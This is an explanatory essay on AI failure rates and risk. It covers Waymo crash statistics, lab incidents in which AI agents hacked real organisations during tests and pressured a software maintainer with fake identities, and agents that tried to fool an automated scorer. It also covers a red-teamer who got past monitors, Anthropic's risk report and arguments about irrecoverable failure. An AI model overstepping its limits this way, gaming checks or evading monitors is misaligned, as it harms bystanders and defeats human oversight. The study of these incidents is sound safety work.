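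Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because busy districts tend to have more crashes. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate to account for the 32% that go unreported to the police, by a federal estimate. Without this adjustment, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

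Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes, rather than crashes, because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing crashes per mile for people with crashed vehicles per mile for Waymo would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

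The comparison has several gaps. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow. The comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records of human drivers' crashes leave out such vehicles too. Nor do the results show how safe the cars are on freeways, where Waymo paused driverless rides in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

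The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and exhausted ones. That is the right baseline for asking whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but the comparison doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo has tested its software against a model of such a driver in specific traffic conflicts. It can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

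The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has independently confirmed the main result on a smaller sample. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure.

The reduction was 68% for crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* based this figure on researchers' judgments, from crash descriptions, of whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered, from several companies, would have been reported. Stricter or looser readers would have produced a different rate.

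This broader measure also varied much more between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo stopped showing police-reported crashes on its website in 2025 but still offers the results for download. Waymo (2025) explained that California's records systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look safer. The missing records could account for some of San Francisco's result, but they should also affect Los Angeles, where the reduction was 71%.

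Other companies report their crashes but not their miles, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The best evidence on driverless cars is therefore mostly about one company.

### Serious misconduct

Some failures are worse than a wrong answer or a dented car because the system actively does harm in pursuit of its task. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment.

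Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the incident that most worried the company, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a real security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's.

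Anthropic published a fuller review in September. It had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

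| Transcripts in the count | Number | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests with possible internet access | About 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Wider search, signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Wider search, all transcripts | About 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The last rate is about 2,600 times lower than the first, even though Anthropic had found one more incident. The rate fell because Anthropic widened its search, not because the models behaved better. The wider search included training exercises, logs from helper agents and many tests unrelated to security, and in most of these Claude had little opportunity or reason to attack a real system.

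The right denominator depends on the decision. For a laboratory about to run a hacking test, the first rate is more relevant because it comes from similar tests. The last rate roughly indicates how rare such incidents are across a large amount of Anthropic's testing and training. The review did not estimate how often Claude does such things in ordinary use by customers. Anthropic considers them unlikely there because users are not telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack and extra safeguards are running.

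The number of failures is also debatable. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four separate runs of one test, all against the same target. If runs are counted instead of incidents, the first search found six, or about 1 in 23,500 if each run produced one transcript. These runs also involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each, much longer than a typical chat, so a rate per hour would be different again.

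These rates are also minimums, since they count only the incidents that Anthropic's searches caught. When the company later tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the target as simulated based on that reasoning.

The failure rate is much higher once the circumstances that led to an incident are already in place. Anthropic built a simulated security test with a faulty set-up, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. But the rates in the transcript search were evidently low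 in large part because Claude seldom met such a situation, and they could rise quickly if such situations became common.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded a high failure rate in a hacking exercise with internet access. It ran the exercise 122 times in July 2026 with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent went beyond the exercise and took action against real people or organisations (UK AISI, *Incident Report*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. The other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate of about 3%.

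In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

With only 43 runs, the underlying rate for Mythos 5 in this exercise could plausibly be from about 10% to 35%. That range assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so in some of the nine runs the agent may have been following an earlier agent's bad idea.

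The set-up also made misconduct more likely. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to test the models' full capabilities. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI says the mistake does not fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. It also says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

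AISI's researchers later recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. They therefore advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment (pursuing goals that developers and users did not intend), even if the model's reasoning describes the victims as simulated. Dismissing those cases would lower the reported failure rate without any change in the model's behaviour.

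## Are the dangers of present AI systems modest?

Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and METR agreed after reviewing two parts of Anthropic's case. Their conclusion covered only a few kinds of disaster and the models Anthropic had in July. It did not cover the suicides and other harms that several US states blame on a chatbot, or the part AI may have played in a military strike on a school.

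### The case for modest danger

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker considered failures of narrow AI about as tolerable as ordinary security failures, but security failures vary widely in size. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. Failures of narrow AI could therefore be no worse than past security failures and still cause very large losses, though the world recovered from NotPetya.

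Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to change the world a great deal, but over decades, because organisations take much longer to rely on a new method than researchers take to invent it. Factory owners needed about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

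They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, which gives people time to find failures while they are small. For example, an AI that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with a major one.

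Narayanan and Kapoor would also put most defences against misuse outside the model. A model that writes a marketing email can't detect whether the user is planning fraud, but an email provider can scan the message for suspicious links.

Their later writing made the claim narrower than its critics often assume. In a September 2025 guide to the paper, they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later, they published a list of shared views in the magazine *Asterisk* with members of the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes a rapid takeover by AI. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do more or less everything people can, and that such an AI would not be normal if it were developed and put to use soon.

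AI has gained users much faster than electricity did, but that alone doesn't refute the argument, because a billion people can ask a chatbot for recipes without giving it control of anything important. A more serious objection is that slow adoption protects only the organisations that adopt slowly. AI companies use their newest models themselves, often before anyone else has access, and give them powerful tools for research and testing. An accident could happen there before any hospital or bank has decided whether to trust the model.

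Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who favours AI regulation, questions whether AI is the right thing to worry about. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), he treats risk as the product of a hazard, exposure to it and vulnerability to it. If someone used AI to design a deadly virus, he argues, the hazard would be the virus. Someone might eventually design it without AI, so a society that feared such viruses should spend more on public health and on deterring people from making them.

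Benthall is right that better defences against viruses would help no matter who designs the viruses. But AI could still add a lot of risk. It could lead to a virus being made years earlier, leaving less time for vaccine research, or make one cheap enough for many more people to attempt.

### Can unreliable agents carry out a long plan?

Another reason to expect modest harm is that a catastrophe would probably take many steps, and agents often fail at long tasks. Suppose an agent must complete ten stages, such as stealing a password, copying its own files and renting a server under a false name. If it has an even chance of succeeding at each, it will complete the plan about once in 1,000 attempts.

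METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5 gave this argument some support. Before the model's release in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it also chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

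A success rate of one in 1,000 is reassuring only if agents make few attempts. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The usual protection against repeated attempts is that somebody notices the failures. Even if a company's monitors had a 5% chance of catching each attempt, an agent would have only about a 0.6% chance of making 100 attempts unnoticed.

This calculation assumes that the monitors have an independent chance of catching each attempt. A monitor that misses one kind of attempt could miss all 100 if they were all of that kind. Anthropic, for instance, found its models' break-ins at three outside organisations only when it later searched its records.

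To test how well such monitors work, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and trying to get past the software that watches the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026), but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Models usually plan in writing that monitors can read, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

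The safety of present systems therefore depends partly on their thinking out loud. An agent that could plan a break-in without writing the plan down would be much more dangerous, even if it were no better at breaking in.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thought it plausible that these agents could start a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going while the company tries to shut it down, so the risk of catastrophe could still be low. But the finding suggests that agents' unreliability no longer rules out the first steps of a harmful plan.

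### Anthropic's verdict in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a 186-page assessment of the models the company had on 15 July 2026. They included Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall and used only by Anthropic's staff. The report covers three sources of catastrophe: misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

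Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. This is the risk that a model with access to an important organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. For example, the model might falsify safety research or plant a weakness in software for a future model to exploit.

Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low. The danger is that AI speeds up research so much that a country or company suddenly gains enormous power, or that people lose control of the technology. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before, because its models had reached the ceiling of its best tests. On a measure of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3%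 for Mythos 5.

Anthropic raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than low, after it discovered a gap in its safeguards. The company runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, these filters did not run on its contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors may all have been harmless, but Anthropic had underestimated the risk, and no failure had been visible enough to prompt a correction.

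Anthropic's argument about misalignment is the most detailed. For each kind of misalignment, it breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The company then judges three kinds of misalignment separately.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
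|---|---|---|
| Already known | It exists, but its expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, and present in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Most of these judgements depend on the further claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to check on them. Finding little misconduct after a thorough search is good evidence that there is little, but the evidence is much weaker if models can hide misconduct well. Anthropic lists this among the assessment's main limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

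Together, these judgements implied a very low risk. Anthropic instead rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in a critique of the assessment. The higher rating therefore doesn't mean Anthropic had found a new route to catastrophe.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that "low" is about the right risk rating for these models but finds many of the supporting arguments weak. He doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misconduct, given how long it overlooked the real break-ins during its own tests. He also questions how reassuring it is that misalignment appears only in particular situations, since these might be situations where the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or where it has a lot to gain.

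His objection to the scope of the assessment is harder to answer. Anthropic concentrated on eight routes to catastrophe and on models that do harm intentionally, leaving out mistakes and careless work. A model could also corrupt safety research by accident while cheating at something else. Even a careful assessor can miss a route, and a low risk from each of the eight supports a low total only if the list is nearly complete.

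### What METR made of it

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October and the automated research argument in November. In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

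METR had far more access, including extensive private data, for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but disagreed about how close they were to something more dangerous. Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research to roughly double the pace of progress before AI helped. Anthropic held that its July models had not crossed this threshold, but METR thought it plausible that they had.

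METR published a broader study of Anthropic's research on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the work. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

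METR had previously agreed with a conclusion of Anthropic's while rejecting the argument for it. In February, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

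A developer can correctly judge that its models pose little danger without having properly established why. This does little harm while the models are far from dangerous. As they get closer, a weak argument is more likely to lead to a wrong conclusion, and relying on public use to supply the missing evidence becomes riskier.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a highly capable unreleased research model, and describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and compromised accounts across four services, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was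 minimal.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the small amount of damage is misleading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a group of agents with similar misalignment but greater capability could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be at least 20 times the damage NotPetya did. He uses the incident to argue for slower development across the industry.

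Damage may have been low because the agents lacked the skill to do more, because they had no reason to, because defenders stopped them in time, or because of luck. These explanations have different implications for the next model, and only the first fits Amodei's argument well.

The agents were skilled enough to find a previously unknown flaw in the software OpenAI used to store code packages, and they used it to reach the internet. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Most were looking for information about the automated scorer that would mark their work, so they could fool it. Their limited aims probably explain much of why the damage was limited.

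This weakens the inference from the Hugging Face attack to a botnet. More capable agents with the same aim might cheat more neatly, and hijacking the internet would not obviously help them pass a test. Amodei also assumes that misalignment stays constant as capability grows, but Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in its simulated test. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

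But the agents' aims didn't protect bystanders either. They attacked a company because doing so seemed useful, although they had no instructions to attack it. If a harder task had made it useful to hijack a million computers, nothing in their behaviour suggests they would have refused. The product safeguards didn't help because the research test ran without them.

The attack also undermines the argument that unreliable agents can't carry out long plans. Agents with separate tasks used improvised message boards to share what they had learned, so one agent's failure could help the rest. Some volunteered for experiments that put their own tasks at risk. When hundreds of agents can divide up the work and retry the parts that fail, the chance that a single agent completes every step matters much less.

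The attack on Hugging Face followed two warnings. In May, OpenAI's agents used the same package software to send each other messages, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Neither incident led to changes that prevented the attack. Anthropic expects repeated misconduct to be detected and then remedied, but that expectation did not hold at OpenAI.

We can learn little about rare, expensive incidents from a short record of cheap ones. Suppose each incident has a 1% chance of costing $100 billion and otherwise costs $100,000. There is about a 90% chance that the first ten incidents will all be cheap. Anyone who judged the risk by those ten would estimate the average cost at $100,000, when the true average is about $1 billion. These figures are invented to illustrate the point, and they don't show that the next attack will be a disaster.

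Companies and commentators have financial and political reasons to interpret such events in particular ways. Benthall notes that warnings about extinction returned to the news just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic, by contrast, had an interest in playing down the danger when it told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a faulty test set-up rather than misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, it later backed away from that explanation. The faulty set-up explains how Claude reached real computers, but not why it attacked them.

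### Harm that people already attribute to AI

The disasters in Anthropic's assessment have not happened. Other harms may have, and whether present dangers look modest depends heavily on whether they count.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The claims remain allegations, and OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

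How large such a harm seems depends on whether it is measured per user or in total. If a hypothetical chatbot with a billion users contributed to 100 deaths a year, each user's average risk would be 1 in 10 million a year, a tenth of the level that Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats as broadly acceptable. But the total would be about the same as a mid-sized airliner crash every year, which no regulator would ignore.

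Some users also bear more risk than the average. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Out of a billion users, that would be 1.5 million people. If all 100 deaths were among them, their risk would be about 1 in 15,000 a year, close to the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The actual risk per person would be somewhat lower, because different people are in crisis in different weeks and the group over a year is therefore larger than 1.5 million.

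A fair count would also need a baseline. Some people who talk to a chatbot about suicide would have died by suicide anyway, and a chatbot that directs someone to help may save a life that nobody records. The lawsuits can establish whether OpenAI was at fault in particular cases, but not whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides overall.

AI's role is even harder to isolate in war. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military used its Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

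Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike.

Even if the software worked as designed, AI could have contributed by letting people choose targets faster than they could check them. A failure rate measured for the model alone would not capture this. Old maps are dangerous with or without AI, but when a system uses them to produce 40 targets an hour, people have little time to notice that a building has become a school.

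If AI did contribute to this strike, it helped cause far more harm than all the publicly known break-ins by AI agents during tests, which killed nobody. The strike would still fall outside the three threats in Anthropic's assessment. The company reasonably focused on those threats because they could lead to much larger disasters, but a low rating for them gives no reason to call AI's overall harm modest.

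Narayanan and Kapoor expect a normal technology to do serious damage, as cars and factories did, and they list inequality, job losses and concentrated power among AI's risks. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether society will have time to respond to each kind of harm as it appears.

### How long a verdict lasts

By the time outsiders have checked an assessment of an AI model, the developer usually has a better model. Anthropic's assessment, published on 14 August, described its models as of 15 July. METR's second review followed on 5 November, nearly four months after that cut-off. If the length of task that models can handle doubled every four months, the newest models by then could do tasks nearly twice as long as the reviewed models could.

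New evidence about a model can also make an earlier verdict on it outdated. Anthropic published its assessment ten days after the UK AI Security Institute reported its incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of that incident, and it didn't publish its own analysis of them until 23 October.

On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The finding that the July models were below the threshold may have been correct, but by November it was of little use for planning.

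Testing new models won't necessarily keep verdicts up to date. METR's 38 tasks were too easy to show the limit of Mythos 5's abilities, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to find that limit through testing alone. By November, it was warning that models' research abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Without hard enough tests, an evaluator has to rely more on trends, staff surveys and the developer's private data.

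The arguments that the danger is modest will also stop holding at different times. The claim that models can't carry out long plans may become false with the next large improvement in capability. Reading models' written reasoning could keep working through several such improvements, but would fail as soon as models could plan without writing or learned to write misleading plans. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has disclosed training that repeatedly exposed its models' reasoning to grading, which could teach them to write reasoning that scores well. The slow pace at which hospitals and power companies hand control to AI may protect the public longest, provided they stay slow and the accident doesn't begin inside an AI company.

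## Why might a single failure be intolerable?

A single failure is hardest to accept when nobody could recover from it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in 2016 that superintelligent AI could fail this way. Its safeguards would then have to work every time, which no safeguard does. Other writers have reached similar conclusions from the mathematics of gambling and the history of spaceflight. Their arguments strongly support a very low limit on the chance of such a failure, but they support a limit of zero much more weakly.

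### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker started from computer security. (The second author, listed as M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.) People have picked locks, escaped from maximum-security prisons and hijacked aircraft, and Yampolskiy knew of no safeguard in thousands of years that had not eventually failed. He called this pattern the Fundamental Theorem of Security, though he supported it with examples and not with a proof. His argument runs as follows:

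1. Every security system eventually fails.
2. If the safeguards on a superintelligent system fail, everyone may lose everything.
3. People would get no second attempt, so they could not learn from the failure.
4. The failure could not be partial, because people either control a superintelligence or they don't.
5. The safeguards must therefore never fail.
6. Since every security system eventually fails, nobody can meet that requirement.

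Yampolskiy also pointed out that societies have spent thousands of years trying to make people safe through law, religion, education and punishment, yet people still steal and kill. He saw no reason to expect more success with a machine as capable as a person.

He didn't expect testing to solve the problem either. Software companies often release nearly finished programs to volunteers, who report the faults they find, but he thought a superintelligence could be tested only once.

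Yampolskiy did not call for a ban in 2016 because he saw no way to make one work. Computing was becoming so cheap that he thought a small team might build the first general AI in a garage. But he thought people could get most of the benefits from narrow AI such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could not sort mail.

He has since changed his mind about a ban. In an interview recorded on 1 September 2026 for the podcast The Great Simplification, he called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence and said a pause would not be enough. He wants the United States and China to press the leading companies to stop at the same time. He still favours narrow tools, such as a model that only predicts how proteins fold.

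A ban may also look more practical than it did in 2016. Yampolskiy said in the interview that only the United States and China seem to be training the most powerful models, and inspectors could find a giant data centre far more easily than a project in a garage. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that would ban such systems.

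Yampolskiy is well known for putting the chance that AI causes human extinction above 99%. He explained in the interview that the figure only expresses his belief that nobody can build a controlled superintelligence, much as he would give zero odds to a perpetual motion machine. The figure therefore depends on his argument and adds no separate evidence about how likely extinction is.

### Does every safeguard fail in the end?

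If a safeguard has the same small chance of failing every year, it will almost certainly fail if people rely on it for long enough. A 1% chance each year means about a 63% chance of at least one failure over a century.

| Chance of failure each year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

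The chances also add up across companies. If ten companies each run a system with an independent 0.1% chance a year of an irrecoverable failure, the world faces about a 1% chance of one each year.

These figures assume that the yearly chance of failure stays the same. If it instead starts at 1% and falls with the square of the number of years, to a quarter of 1% in the second year and a ninth of 1% in the third, the total chance of failure never exceeds about 1.7%. If it falls more slowly, to half of 1% in the second year and a third of 1% in the third, failure is still certain eventually, but the total chance after a century is only about 5%, and it would take around 10⁴³ years to reach 63%.

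So a safeguard might never fail if people improve it quickly enough, and one that will fail only in the very distant future may be good enough. Yampolskiy's wording makes his theorem hard to test. He advised anyone whose security system had not failed to "just wait longer", so no record of success, however long, could count against the theorem.

He has a better argument for why the risk from AI in particular might not fall. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disagreements about AI risk, breaks what he said in an earlier interview into separate premises. In this version, permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, while it keeps learning, modifies itself and meets people who want to misuse it. Mathematical checks on the code could come close to certainty but never reach it. A system that modifies itself could also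 store parts of its code where the checks would not cover them.

Under those conditions, the risk could rise over time, since each new version would introduce faults nobody had seen before. But software can have many bugs and never fail catastrophically. Airliners fly with imperfect software, and their designers make sure no single fault can bring the aircraft down. Yampolskiy's requirement of zero bugs is stricter than necessary for his conclusion, because only the bugs that lead to a loss of control matter.

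### Ruin

Even when each risk is worth taking on average, someone who keeps taking such risks can lose everything. Suppose 1,000 people play a game in which each round has a 90% chance of multiplying a player's money by 1.5 and a 10% chance of wiping it out. The average gain is 35% a round. After 20 rounds, the group should have about 400 times the money it started with, but about 880 of the players will have nothing.

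An investor who backed all 1,000 players could rely on the average because the winners would more than cover the losers, but a single player can't, because anyone who runs out of money can't keep playing to win it back. Insurers can pool the losses from thousands of car crashes in the same way as the investor, but there is only one humanity, so if it went extinct there would be no survivors whose gains could make up for the loss.

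Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base a rule for public policy on the need to avoid ruin, which they compare to an absorbing barrier, where a process stops for good. They warn that people accept a tiny chance of ruin as a one-off, survive it, and then find the next one just as reasonable. If each decision carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 6,900 decisions.

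Their rule is that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the whole public unless it is nearly certain to be safe. The burden of proof is on the people who propose the action, not on those who oppose it. They argue that waiting for evidence won't work, because the first clear evidence of ruin would be the ruin itself.

Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the harm from ruin as infinite, because it lasts forever. They say that destroying all of a system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because it also removes the system's future. If the harm is infinite, any chance of ruin above zero makes the expected harm infinite too, and no finite benefit can outweigh it.

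However, if extinction counts as infinite harm, a 1 in 10 chance of it and a 1 in a trillion chance both have infinite expected harm, so the calculation gives a developer no reason to prefer the safer design. It also gives no guidance if avoiding AI carries some chance of extinction too, for instance from a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop.

The argument about repeated risks doesn't depend on treating any harm as infinite. Even if we count only the deaths of the eight billion people now alive, a 1 in a million chance of extinction has an expected toll of 8,000 lives. Anyone who also values future generations will want a lower limit on acceptable risk. They can still compare one small risk with another, and can add up the risks of all future decisions before approving the first.

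### The first critical attempt

Yampolskiy doubts that anyone could keep a superintelligence safe forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI focus on the earlier problem of making one safe on the first try. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers say they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes the first critical try as the first time people run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Yudkowsky argues that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand but can't correct a sufficiently bad mistake afterwards. He doesn't think the problem is impossible in itself, and wrote that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were right. Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues in the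 Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* that there are no retries with superintelligence, and calls for an international ban on research towards it.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with spacecraft that nobody could reach to repair. NASA's engineers designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could fix problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982, they sent an update to help its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna. The engineers could not send another update to correct the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

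NASA lost the $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during 11 months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had tested equipment on the ground and understood the physics well, but no test had reproduced 11 months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky expects a far wider gap between testing weaker AI and running a superintelligence, especially because developers understand how their models work inside far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft.

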